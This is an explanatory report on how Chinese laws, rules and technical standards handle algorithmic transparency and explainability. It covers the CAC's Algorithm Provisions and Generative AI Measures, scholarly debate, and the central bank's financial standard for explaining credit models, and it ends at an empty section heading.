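# Algorithmic Transparency and Explainability in Chinese Regulation

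## The regulators, the rules and the basic terms

Since 2021, China has adopted laws, ministerial rules and technical standards that require companies to disclose information about their algorithms. The rules cover recommendation feeds, search rankings, the dispatch of delivery riders, and generative AI such as chatbots and image generators. Companies must file certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. They must also assess the risks themselves, tell users in outline how the algorithms work, and explain some automated decisions to the people affected. The information disclosed varies greatly by recipient, even for a single app.

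When a viewer opens a short-video app, an algorithm picks her next clip from millions, based on what she has watched, skipped and liked. The Algorithm Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, govern such recommendation services. An English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), is available from DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. A popular video app has what the Provisions call "public opinion properties", so the company must file details of its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The filing (*beian*) includes the type of algorithm, its field of use, the text the company proposes to publish, and a self-assessment report describing the algorithm, its risks and its safeguards. Officials may also inspect the service later, and the company must then supply data and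 technical help.

The company has to disclose less to the viewer. It must tell her clearly that an algorithm recommends the clips, and publish a summary of the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must also let her delete the interest tags it has attached to her and turn off personalized recommendations. It must explain more to her only if the algorithm has a major influence on her rights and interests, and one clip in a feed is unlikely to meet that standard.

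The public gets very little information about registered algorithms. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese register with the British one and found that the CAC releases its list in batches, as Word documents, with no search tool. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. The CAC holds the technical detail but does not publish it, so a journalist probably could not learn from the register whether a feed favours watch time over variety.

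### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means making information about an algorithm available to someone, who may be the regulator, the users, the person affected by a decision, or the public. The term is of little use unless one specifies which. For example, the video app is fairly transparent to the CAC but barely so to the journalist.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable reasons for how an algorithm works or why it produced a given result. An algorithm can have either transparency or explainability without the other. A company could give inspectors its entire ranking model, including millions of numerical parameters, and they might still be unable to work out why the model put one clip above another. Alternatively, the app could show "because you follow cooking accounts" under a clip, which is easy to understand but discloses almost nothing about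 the system and may not be the real reason.

One article of the CAC's (国家互联网信息办公室) 2021 Algorithm Provisions (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*) encourages, but does not require, companies to improve transparency (透明度, *toumingdu*) and explainability (可解释性, *kejieshixing*). English readers can miss that the article names both, because DigiChina translates the second term as "understandability".

Explanations also differ in scope. One may cover the system as a whole, such as what the feed is designed to maximise, which data it uses and what its main steps are. Another may cover a single decision, such as why a platform cut the reach of one creator's video or why a lender's model turned down an applicant. For a large neural network, a single decision is usually harder to explain, because engineers can state what they trained the model to do and still be unable to trace one output back to its causes.

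Some rules require companies to disclose only that they are using AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview from a legal directory, describes two recent sets of Chinese rules of this kind. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden marker in the file's metadata. Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to make clear that the companion is a machine. A viewer can learn from a content label that AI made a clip, but not why the clip was shown to her.

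### The regulators

China has no dedicated AI regulator. The Algorithm Provisions make the CAC responsible for "overall coordination" and leave supervision to several bodies, each within its own field. Three of them signed the Provisions alongside the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and promotes the AI industry. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, deals with AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and other cybercrime. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection, including algorithms that treat customers unequally.

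An earlier draft named only the CAC. The final version added the other three agencies and an article against using algorithms to hinder competitors. In a note to DigiChina's translation, Graham Webster thinks this article likely reflects the market regulator's involvement.

The CAC, which receives video apps' filings, is an unusual regulator because it is tied to the Communist Party as well as the state. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the Party's central commission for cyberspace affairs and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

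Each province has its own internet office below the national CAC. These offices coordinate local supervision and can accept filings and issue filing numbers. They have a bigger role for large AI models. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations and testing with local offices, but found no explicit legal basis for this practice.

TC260 is the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It has no supervisory role, but it has influence because its standards supply the detail behind ministerial rules. For example, a rule may require a service to be safe, and a TC260 standard then sets out what to test and how. The Standardisation Administration of China issues the finished national standards, including 27 on AI in 2025, by Legal 500's count.

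### Which rules bind

Chinese rules come in ranks, and a lower rank must give way to a higher one.

| Rank | Who makes it | Example | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Network Data Security Management Regulations | Yes |
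| Departmental rule | The CAC and ministries | Algorithm Provisions | Yes |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services | Not in law |
| Practice guide | TC260 | 2023 guide to labelling the output of generative AI | No |

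Documents titled "Measures" can differ in legal rank. The Internet Information Services Measures of 2000 are an administrative regulation, while the Generative AI Measures, the interim rules on public generative AI services in force since 15 August 2023, are a departmental rule.

Most of the duties specific to algorithms come from rules at this departmental level. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of Chinese law, classes the Algorithm Provisions as a departmental rule valid nationwide. Pi and colleagues point out that such rules rank fairly low but are the main instrument agencies use to impose duties in practice. The penalties reflect this low rank. For breaches of the filing and user-notice duties, any penalty in a higher law applies. If there is none, the fine is 10,000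 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The serious legal threats therefore come mainly from the data and cybersecurity laws and from the power to suspend a service.

A company does not break the law merely by departing from a recommended standard, but regulators refer to these standards when they judge compliance. Pi and colleagues call one of them, the Basic Safety Requirements, a de facto benchmark for the filing of large models. A company that needs the CAC's acceptance before it can release a chatbot therefore has little practical freedom to ignore it.

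Industry associations also write standards, which carry even less weight. A recent example is the Internet Society of China's (中国互联网协会) *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms. It applies to companies that choose to adopt it.

### From the 2021 Guiding Opinions to the rules of 2026

The system began with a policy document that stands outside these ranks. In September 2021 nine agencies sent their provincial counterparts a plan for the governance of algorithms, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). They gave themselves about three years to set up risk monitoring, security assessments, ethics reviews, a filing system and penalties for violations. They also wanted companies to disclose their algorithms' "optimization objectives" and "decision-making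 standards" and to explain results. The plan bound no company directly. Binding rules followed within months:

- 17 September 2021: the nine agencies issue the Guiding Opinions.
- 1 November 2021: the PIPL takes effect.
- 1 March 2022: the Algorithm Provisions take effect. The CAC publishes its first list of filed algorithms that August.
- 10 January 2023: the Deep Synthesis Provisions extend filing to AI-generated images, video and voices.
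- 15 August 2023: the Generative AI Measures take effect.
- 1 September 2025: the labelling rules for AI-generated content take effect, together with the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.
- 1 January 2026: an amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect, with a new article on AI that backs innovation and calls for ethics rules and safety supervision.
- March 2026: trial rules on the ethics review of AI take effect.
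- July 2026: the rules on AI companions take effect.

This sequence produced two separate procedures with confusingly similar names. The algorithm filing concerns what a particular service does to its users. The generative AI filing is a more demanding review of a generative model or service before its public release. A lighter provincial procedure, registration (*dengji*), serves mainly for products built on a model that someone else has already filed. The official totals therefore measure different things. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm register as of November 2025. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文), wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that more than 1,300 generative AI services had completed their filing (*以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, 2026).

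As of early December 2026, China still has no single AI law. The State Council announced work towards one a few months after ChatGPT appeared, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Scholars have since published model drafts, but the government has not published a draft of its own. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, as reported in China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).

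Official language has since become more favourable to an AI law. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up "fundamental, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin (财新网) reported the remark in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that no unified national law yet existed. Three days later the standing committee closed a session at which it passed laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Its only AI item, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), was to ratify an agreement founding an international AI cooperation body. Zhuang's article of 1 December lists upcoming legislation, including a law against online abuse, but does not mention an AI law.

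In July, the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) released a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the 2000 regulation on which the Algorithm Provisions partly rest, for a second round of public comment. The draft would set out the division of responsibilities among the CAC, the telecoms ministry, the police and the state security organs in an administrative regulation, which ranks one level above the Algorithm Provisions.

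### Control of content and protection of consumers

All these texts aim both to control what people see online for political purposes and to protect users, consumers and workers from the companies that serve or manage them. The Guiding Opinions mention "ideological security", social fairness and the rights of internet users in a single sentence, and their signatories include both the propaganda department and the market regulator. The Algorithm Provisions require platforms to give prominence to "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending searches. They also forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits and include articles on children, the elderly and workers who take orders from an app.

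Algorithms matter politically because they determine which permitted posts reach hundreds of millions of people, something regulators cannot control just by deleting forbidden posts. Zhuang writes that regulation has widened from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He also cites a statement by Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, that the Party cannot pass the test of long-term rule unless it passes the test of the internet. A regulator who holds that view will want to know how a feed works, but will have less reason to want everyone else to know.

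The texts suggest that the consumer language is meant seriously. The option to turn off recommendations has no obvious use for censorship, and it addresses a real complaint. A Chinese commentary on the Provisions, translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, opens with the familiar worry that phone apps can "read your mind" and presents the option as a response to users' actual needs. The protection has limits, though. The final Provisions dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

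The two aims also come with different duties. A service must file if it meets the public-opinion test, meaning that it has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation. Harm to consumers is not a criterion. The duties to notify users, offer an off switch and price fairly apply to recommendation services whether or not they meet that test. Under the text as written, an algorithm that overcharges loyal customers could break the pricing rule without having to appear in the register. In practice the CAC reads the test broadly, and Pi and colleagues found that it covers all public-facing AI services.

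## What Chinese law requires under the names of transparency and explainability

Chinese rules require companies to publish an outline of how their recommendation algorithms work, but do not require them to make those algorithms explainable. This distinction depends on a few verbs in the Algorithm Provisions, and English summaries often leave it out.

### Articles 4, 12 and 16 of the Algorithm Provisions

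Three articles carry most of the weight. The table follows the official Chinese text.

| Article | Verb | What it covers | Penalty in the Provisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Must (应当, *yingdang*) | Following the principle of "openness and transparency", alongside fairness, sound reasoning and good faith | No |
| 12 | Encourages (鼓励, *guli*) | Improving the transparency and explainability of the rules for search, ranking, selection, pushing and display | No |
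| 16 | Must (应当) | Telling users clearly about the recommendation service, and publishing its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms | Yes |

Article 4 is worded as a requirement but names no specific act, so a company cannot tell from it what to publish or for whom. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in March 2022, describes the article as bringing ethical principles into law and argues that the law must rely partly on ethics while the technology is changing fast. The article probably matters most as a guide to interpreting the other articles.

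Article 12 is the only place in the Provisions where the word "explainability" appears, and it applies to the platform's rules, not individual results. A platform that followed it would explain how it ranks videos in general, but could still decline to tell a creator why one of her videos ranked low. The same sentence of Article 12 recommends varying a feed by removing duplicates and spreading similar items apart, and gives the aim as avoiding harm to users and reducing disputes. The article is in the chapter on information services, while the chapter on users' rights begins with Article 16. Article 12 thus treats explainability as part of good platform management and doesn't entitle anyone outside the company to it.

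Article 16 is binding, but the words "basic", "main" and "in a suitable manner" let the company largely decide how much detail to give. Article 7 separately requires the company to draw up and publish rules for its recommendation service, but the law only encourages it to make its ranking rules clear enough to follow.

Stronger claims are easy to find in English-language sources. TechTarget's *China's AI regulations face technical challenge*, a news report on the Provisions, described them as requiring businesses to provide explainable algorithms. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, cites Articles 7 and 12 for a requirement to disclose the rules of search and ranking, but only Article 7 supports that reading, and only in part.

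### What changed after the August 2021 draft

The CAC's draft of 27 August 2021 was stricter. In DigiChina's translation of the draft (2021), and in the Chinese original printed with it, Article 12 used "must" and was on the list of punishable breaches. The final text, which the four agencies issued on 31 December, replaced "must" with "encourages" and removed the article from the list. It also added "main" before "operating mechanisms" in what is now Article 16, which allows a company to leave out whatever it considers minor.

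The final Provisions also changed the clause on individual explanations. Under the draft, users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights and interests could demand an explanation, together with improvements or a remedy. Final Article 17 instead requires the company to explain "according to the law" where the algorithm does have such an influence, and to bear the corresponding liability. A user's belief is no longer enough to trigger the duty, although the PIPL separately lets individuals ask for an explanation of some automated decisions. The change loosened the clause in part, but the final Provisions also contain their own penalty for breaching it, whereas the draft relied on other laws.

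The Guiding Opinions came out between the two versions and call for more than either. Article 16 calls for the "purpose and intent" of the service rather than the optimisation objectives and decision-making standards in the Opinions.

An optimisation objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to increase, such as minutes watched or the chance of a purchase. A purpose can be much vaguer. "Helping users find videos they enjoy" and "maximising expected watch time" may both describe the same feed, but only the second gives a viewer much idea of why she keeps watching late into the night. A company that publishes only the first can fairly claim to have met the purpose requirement in Article 16.

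The Opinions are less demanding about explainability. They call for officials to "guide" the use of algorithms towards being transparent and explainable (透明可释, *touming keshi*). DigiChina translates this as "fully interpretable", but in the Chinese "fully" belongs to the next clause, on protecting users' rights. The Opinions also call for stronger protection of intellectual property in algorithms, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. They are more ambitious for the state's own purposes, and envisage specialist teams that would analyse algorithmic mechanisms in depth and look for design flaws and ideological, social and ethical risks.

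### The Generative AI Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) mention transparency but not explainability. Under Article 4, in an English version, providers are to "take effective measures to improve the transparency of generative artificial intelligence services". The Chinese text makes this compulsory, because an opening "must" applies to everything in the article. But the clause does not specify who should be able to see what, or how much improvement is enough. The same clause also covers the accuracy and reliability of output, and it reads more like a quality target than a duty to disclose.

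Article 10 sets a more concrete duty towards the public. Providers must state openly which users, occasions and purposes their service suits. A chatbot company can do that without disclosing how its model works or what data it was trained on.

Inspectors can ask for far more. Under Article 19, a provider must, on request, explain the source, scale and type of its training data, the rules for labelling the data, and the algorithm's mechanisms and underlying principles (机制机理, *jizhi jili*). It must also supply technical and data support. The list does not mention the model's type, size or architecture, but "mechanisms" and the closing "etc." are broad enough for an inspector to ask about them.

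Some of these items are easy to hand over. Article 8 already requires providers that label data to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, so the document should exist. The mechanisms of a large language model are harder to explain, because engineers can rarely trace a single output to its causes. Article 19 uses the verb *shuoming* (说明), to give an account of something, as does Article 17 of the Algorithm Provisions. A description of the model's design and training would probably satisfy Article 19. If regulators read it as requiring providers to explain the causes of particular outputs, few could comply.

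The Measures forbid inspectors to leak any trade secrets, state secrets or personal information they learn. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally owes no explanation under Article 19.

### The missing definition

None of these texts defines "transparent" or "explainable", though the Algorithm Provisions define recommendation technology and the Generative AI Measures define generative AI technology, its providers and its users. The texts also set no threshold, such as how well an ordinary user must understand a notice or how closely an explanation must match what the model does.

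Non-binding documents add further terms. The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a September 2021 code from an expert committee under the science ministry, call on developers to improve "transparency, explainability, comprehensibility, reliability, and controllability", as quoted in Yulu Pi's *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023). The code thus treats explainability and comprehensibility as separate qualities. For finance, the central bank has gone further with a 2021 standard that, Wang notes, includes criteria for evaluating explainability, but it does not bind companies either.

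The vagueness is mostly convenient for companies, since a short, general notice is easy to write and reveals little to competitors. There are also respectable reasons for limiting disclosure. Wang points out that loan applicants who knew exactly how a credit model weighed their records could adjust the inputs to get a better score, and Pi warns that rigid explainability rules could burden businesses and hold back the technology. The drawback is that a company cannot know in advance whether its notice is good enough, and officials can demand more without amending the rules. In August 2025, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025), the internet regulator in Beijing ordered major platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, although Article 16 had required much the same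 since March 2022.

This vagueness gives regulators discretion but makes some violations harder to prove. They can easily show that a platform published nothing, while it is much harder to show that a bland paragraph does not adequately describe "main operating mechanisms" when nobody has defined the term. Courts have a similar problem. Wan and Peng (2024), in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*, argue that algorithmic transparency has a place in legislation but no clear standard in litigation, where it faces defences based on privacy, personal information and trade secrets. They want technical standards to fill the gap. Users are probably worst off, because they have no standard to cite when they complain that an explanation is inadequate.

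A new statute would not necessarily fix this. In 2024 a group of scholars proposed an AI law, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. Its Article 6 would make "transparency and explainability" a binding principle for developers, providers and users of AI, and have them provide and explain, in an appropriate manner, the basic information, purpose and main operating mechanisms of their products. This is nearly the same as Article 16 of the Algorithm Provisions, and it would not by itself get anyone a reason for a particular result.

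### An Jincheng's levels of transparency

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether transparency deserves this much attention. Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟, 2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思*, argued that it is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that the law should rely mainly on holding companies to account after harm occurs, with transparency in a supporting role. *算法透明层次论* (roughly, "a theory of the levels of algorithmic transparency"), by An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023), is the fullest reply. An considers simple verdicts for or against transparency unhelpful because it comes in several kinds with different purposes, techniques and legal needs.

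An Jincheng believes that the process of disclosure has value of its own, beyond its use as a tool for purposes such as gathering evidence of discrimination or improving a model. If transparency were only a tool, other tools could replace it. A borrower who learns how a bank's model assessed her can change what she does and apply again, which gives her some control over the outcome. Companies also behave better when they know that others are watching, even where nobody could win a lawsuit against them.

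He divides transparency techniques into model-centred ones, which cover the whole system, and user-centred ones, which cover one person's result. He also distinguishes transparency built into a model from transparency that engineers add later.

Built-in transparency has three parts in his account:

- A model is observable if people can readily follow its logic from outside.
- It is decomposable if someone can explain each component, including the data, the settings and the steps of the calculation.
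- It is simulatable if a person could work through the calculation unaided.

A model may pass one test and fail another. K-means clustering, a common way of sorting customers into groups, is observable because it follows a simple idea. But it is not decomposable, because it starts from randomly chosen points and nobody can give a reason for that choice. A person can easily simulate a single decision tree by hand, but not a large collection of trees.

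Deep neural networks lack much of this built-in transparency, so engineers have to explain them afterwards. One method is to fit a simple model that approximates the complex one around a particular case. Another is the counterfactual explanation, in which an analyst changes one detail of, for example, a rejected credit card application and runs it again. If the application is then approved, that detail mattered. The applicant learns something useful, but very little about the model as a whole.

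An Jincheng then matches these kinds of transparency to three kinds of legal rule because he finds the usual division into hard and soft law too coarse.

| Kind of rule | How it binds | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | The company may decline, but should give reasons | Choosing more transparent designs (Article 12); publishing source code |
| Neutral | Procedure is fixed, content depends on the technology | Individual explanations; filing of parameters; impact assessments; audits |
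| Rigid | No discretion, with serious consequences for a breach | Telling people that an algorithm is making decisions (Article 16) |

A transparency rule should be flexible when transparency is mainly a means to other goals, because trade secrets and freedom of design may outweigh transparency. The rule should be binding when disclosure has value in itself. A binding rule should be neutral if compliance depends on explanation techniques, and rigid if it does not.

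His model for the neutral kind is the shareholder's right to inspect a company's books. The company has to answer within 15 days and give reasons if it refuses, and a court can settle the dispute. If algorithms were treated the same way, someone who asked "why did I get this result?" or "what could I change?" would normally be entitled to an answer, but a request for the workings of the entire model could be refused with reasons.

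He argues that the Chinese rules are inconsistent when measured against this scheme. The Guiding Opinions and the August draft required transparency, but the final Provisions only encouraged it, which he takes as a sign that the drafters were unsure how much force such rules should have.

The charge is only partly convincing. The final text did retreat from the draft, but the Guiding Opinions never used "must" for transparency. They told officials to "promote" it and to "urge" companies to disclose. The final Provisions weaken his complaint further, because they make Article 12 soft and Article 16 hard, as his own scheme would. He has a stronger case against the modest penalties for failing to notify users and the lack of detail on individual explanations. The law requires those explanations but sets no deadline, list of contents or procedure for refusal, so the neutral middle of his scheme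 is largely missing.

He also reads into Article 16 a duty for companies to warn users of an algorithm's potential risks, though the article does not mention risks. He treats the article as rigid because it involves no complex technical detail. That reasoning fits the duty to notify users, but it fits the duty to publish "main operating mechanisms" less well, since someone has to decide which mechanisms are the main ones.

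### Can a company explain a system that keeps changing?

Critics raised a practical objection as soon as the draft appeared. A 2021 article in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, argued that the draft, in aiming for transparency, overlooked how recommenders work. It pointed out that a recommender weighs a very large number of signals, optimizes for several objectives at once and adjusts constantly to how users respond. The same person may get different results an hour later, so a specific outcome is often impossible to reproduce and hard to explain afterwards.

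The article's technical description is sound, but part of its legal argument is mistaken. It cites the "feature databases" in Article 9 as an example of the conflict, apparently taking them for the recommendation model's inputs. These databases are for recognising illegal and harmful content, and a platform can keep one even if its feed changes.

In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Helen Toner of Georgetown University expected the draft's right to an explanation to be hard to enforce because techniques for explaining algorithms were immature. She had doubts even about the duty to show users their tags, since explicit tags are a small part of how Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, chooses videos. Which videos someone watches, and for how long, matters at least as much. TikTok already let users download such data, but it came as a spreadsheet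 with thousands of rows.

Chinese writers usually reply that the law does not require any of this. Before the Provisions existed, Xu Feng (徐凤, 2019) argued in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* that transparency calls for a brief description of such things as an algorithm's logic, function, assumptions, risks and major changes. Zhao Jingwu (赵精武, 2025), writing in a Zhejiang newspaper, compares users to drivers, who need not know how to build an engine but have a right to know a car's safety performance and fuel consumption. He wants platforms to disclose the basic rules and their effects on users, and warns against overwhelming people with information. Practitioners read the duty in much the same way. Xie, Ren and Zhou (解石坡、任正奇、周浪西, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey from the law firm Han Kun, tell companies to explain to users the "basic logic" of recommendation.

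This works as a defence of Article 16. A feed's ranking may change by the minute while its purpose and broad design stay the same for months, and a company can describe those without reconstructing any single result. But the car comparison implies more disclosure than the article requires. Buyers can compare measured fuel consumption across models, whereas Article 16 requires no measurements. It also does not require companies to disclose the effects on users that Zhao wants to see, or the risks and major changes on Xu's list.

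The reply also does not answer Toner's objection when a person wants reasons for one decision, because rules and purposes will not supply them. An Jincheng answers that objection on technical grounds. He cites research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers in this field have inferred a changing system's goals from its behaviour and used them to predict its next choices, which shows that constant updating does not make explanation impossible in principle. His claim that explanation is becoming technically easier is plausible but unproven for the systems that the Provisions mainly govern, because he offers no test of these methods on a commercial feed with hundreds of millions of users.

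## How technical standards turn explainability into tests and documents

Chinese laws and ministerial rules do not define "explainable", so anyone checking a particular model has to turn to technical standards. The most detailed tests come from finance. In March 2021 the central bank, the People's Bank of China (中国人民银行, 2021), published *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (JR/T 0221-2021), a recommended standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance. It drafted the standard with the big state banks and technology companies such as Baidu, Huawei and Tencent's cloud business. The standard is meant for financial institutions, algorithm suppliers and outside assessors.

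The standard covers security, explainability, accuracy and performance (mostly speed). An algorithm must meet the security requirements before a bank can use it, while explainability helps to decide whether it suits the task. The standard defines fourteen terms, including several explanation techniques, but not explainability itself. The closest it comes to a definition is a remark that higher explainability makes an algorithm's internal logic, decision process and goals clearer, and the algorithm easier to understand, apply and manage. A bank's own staff do most of the work of applying and managing its algorithms.

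Each requirement has a method of checking and a criterion for passing. Assessors may read documents, inspect the system, interview staff, examine code and data, or run tests. Some criteria are easy to meet through documentation alone. For example, the choice of input variables must not discriminate, but the assessor checks this by reading the design document, not by comparing outcomes for men and women.

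The standard has no overall score. It applies its full requirements to "funds" scenarios and a lighter set to all others. It doesn't define a funds scenario, though a lending decision is an obvious candidate.

### Different tests for simple and complex models

A regression model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The bank must show the weights, with statistics on how reliable they are and how well the model fits. For a decision tree, it must show the tree and explain the rules. These models largely have what An Jincheng calls built-in transparency.

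When a bank uses such a model, each input variable must also make business sense, the system must record its definition, and at least one numerical measure must support its selection. In funds scenarios, the standard prohibits complicated derived variables that have no business meaning.

The standard exempts deep learning and ensembles (combinations of many simple models) from all these rules on inputs, without giving a reason. Neural networks form their own internal features, which would make some of the rules hard to apply. But ensembles of decision trees normally take the same named variables as a regression, so the exemption seems too wide.

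For these complex models, the bank must instead explain why it needs one and then probe it from outside. In a funds scenario it must use at least three of six methods:

- A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes when the analyst sets one variable, such as income, to a series of values for every applicant.
- Individual conditional expectation draws the same curve separately for each applicant, which can reveal differences that the average hides.
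- Accumulated local effects add up the small changes in the prediction as a variable moves through its range.
- A global surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate the complex one.
- A local surrogate does the same around a single case. The analyst creates variants of the case, gets the complex model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model that gives the closest variants the most weight.
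- Shapley values divide a prediction among the variables, as if they were members of a team sharing its winnings.

To see how Shapley values work, suppose the average applicant scores 600 and one applicant scores 610. Her score would be 640 based on her income alone and 580 based on her debts alone. Income therefore adds 40 points if counted first and 30 if counted second, while debts subtract 20 points if counted first and 30 if counted second. The Shapley values are the averages, 35 for income and minus 25 for debts, which add up to the 10 points between her and the average applicant. With more variables, the calculation averages over every possible order.

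The bank must also use at least two of three example-based methods: identifying representative and unrepresentative cases, finding the training examples that most influenced the model, and testing counterfactuals. The counterfactual test is crude because the assessor reverses one variable and checks whether the result necessarily reverses too. That would miss a refusal that depended on low income and high debts together. Outside funds scenarios, one method from each group is enough.

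### No pass mark for a good explanation

The standard sets numerical thresholds for accuracy. For a yes-or-no prediction in a funds scenario, the model must reach an AUC of at least 0.75. In lending, this means the model must rate a randomly chosen borrower who later defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen one who repays at least 75% of the time. The AUC may differ by no more than 0.1 between training and live use. The standard also sets limits for some security tests. When physical adversarial samples, which are real-world inputs designed to fool the model, make up 10% of the test data, the model's accuracy in a funds scenario may change by no more than 0.05.

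The standard sets no such thresholds for explanations. A bank can measure how closely a global surrogate follows the original model with R², the share of the variation in the original's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. Without a minimum R², a surrogate that reproduced only a third of the variation could pass under the text as written. The standard also doesn't include a test of whether anyone understands the resulting charts, or specify what the bank should do if its three chosen methods disagree about which variable matters most.

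An explanation can also go out of date. *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (Zhang Runchi et al. 张润驰等, 2026), a paper on explainability risk in digital finance, lists explanations that fail after model updates as a main source of that risk, along with complex algorithms, hidden bias in the data and a mismatch between what engineers optimise and what regulators want explained. The central bank's standard partly addresses the updating problem by requiring banks to keep old versions of a model and log each upgrade. However, it sets no schedule for repeating the explanation tests, so a bank could keep perfect version records while its charts still describe an older version of the model.

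ISO's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) starts from the explainability objectives of different groups, including academia, industry and policymakers. The Chinese financial standard is instead organised by stages of model building. This is convenient for an assessor working through a file, but the standard does not specify who needs each explanation or why.

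### A credit-scoring model under the financial standards

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If the bank treats lending as a funds scenario, it needs roughly the following material. The last two rows come from outside the standard.

| Material | Contents | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data record | When and where the bank got the data, how much there is, where it is stored, the sampling method, and a signature or checksum | Assessor |
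| Model-building record | Scripts, software and hardware, the operator, start and end times, successive parameter changes | Assessor |
| Case for a complex model | Why the business needs an ensemble | Assessor |
| Explanation tests | At least three of the six outside methods and two of the three example-based ones | Assessor |
| Pre-launch review | Whether the algorithm meets the requirements | The bank's review committee |
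| Model store and logs | Versions, builders, parameters, input variables, launch dates, alarms and shifts in the data | Bank staff and assessor |
| Risk warning | The algorithm's inherent defects and the risks of using it | Users |
| High-risk report | The use of AI in credit approval | Financial regulator |
| Statement of conformity | Whether the bank meets the standard | Public |

The assessor may come from an outside firm or from the bank itself. The model's records should let an investigator find out who built the model, what data they used, and which version was running on the day of a disputed refusal. The standard treats most of this traceability as part of security. Traceability helps establish responsibility, but even a complete log of how engineers built a model may not show the reason for a refusal.

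The applicant gets much less information. The bank must warn users about the algorithm's defects and risks, but the standard does not require it to tell an applicant why she was rejected. The bank may well already have Shapley values or a local surrogate that would help explain much of the decision, but it has no duty under the standard to share them.

The standard also requires the bank to limit a model's feedback to the minimum that meets users' needs, to prevent attackers from reconstructing the model from its responses. The bank could still give useful reasons within that limit, since "your debts are too high for your income" reveals little about the model. But a cautious security team could cite the same clause to keep explanations vague. A separate recommended standard, JR/T 0287-2023, covers disclosure of information about AI algorithms in finance. An applicant's legal claim to an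 explanation comes mainly from the PIPL.

In June 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued AI guidelines that add to the readers of such documents. Dong Ximiao, chief economist at a finance company, told China Daily (2026) that the guidelines clearly define high-risk uses for the first time and include credit approval among them. A bank's risk management committee must approve these uses, and the bank must report them to the regulator. The board must also make one of its committees responsible for managing AI, according to the text carried by Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026), a financial news site.

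The guidelines also follow the principle that whoever uses AI is responsible for it, as an official explained in Legal Daily's (法治日报) *32项指导意见规范金融领域人工智能健康发展* (2026). A bank that buys its scoring model should therefore not be able to shift responsibility to the supplier.

The guidelines are weaker on explainability. According to Xinhua, they tell institutions to raise transparency and "promote" explainability, which is similar to the encouragement in Article 12 of the Algorithm Provisions. They are firmer on human oversight, which banks must build into the key stages of high-risk uses. A bank would find it easier to document a committee's approval of a model than to show that anyone understood the model. The regulator has promised to punish violations, so the guidelines probably put more pressure on banks than the central bank's standard does.

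The public may learn only that a bank claims to comply with a standard. In a December 2025 declaration, the online bank aiBank (中信百信银行) listed the standards its products and services follow. The list includes JR/T 0221-2021, with "yes" (是) in the compliance column. The entry doesn't name the models the bank assessed, the explanation methods it used or who did the checking.

### Security standards and the Safety Governance Framework

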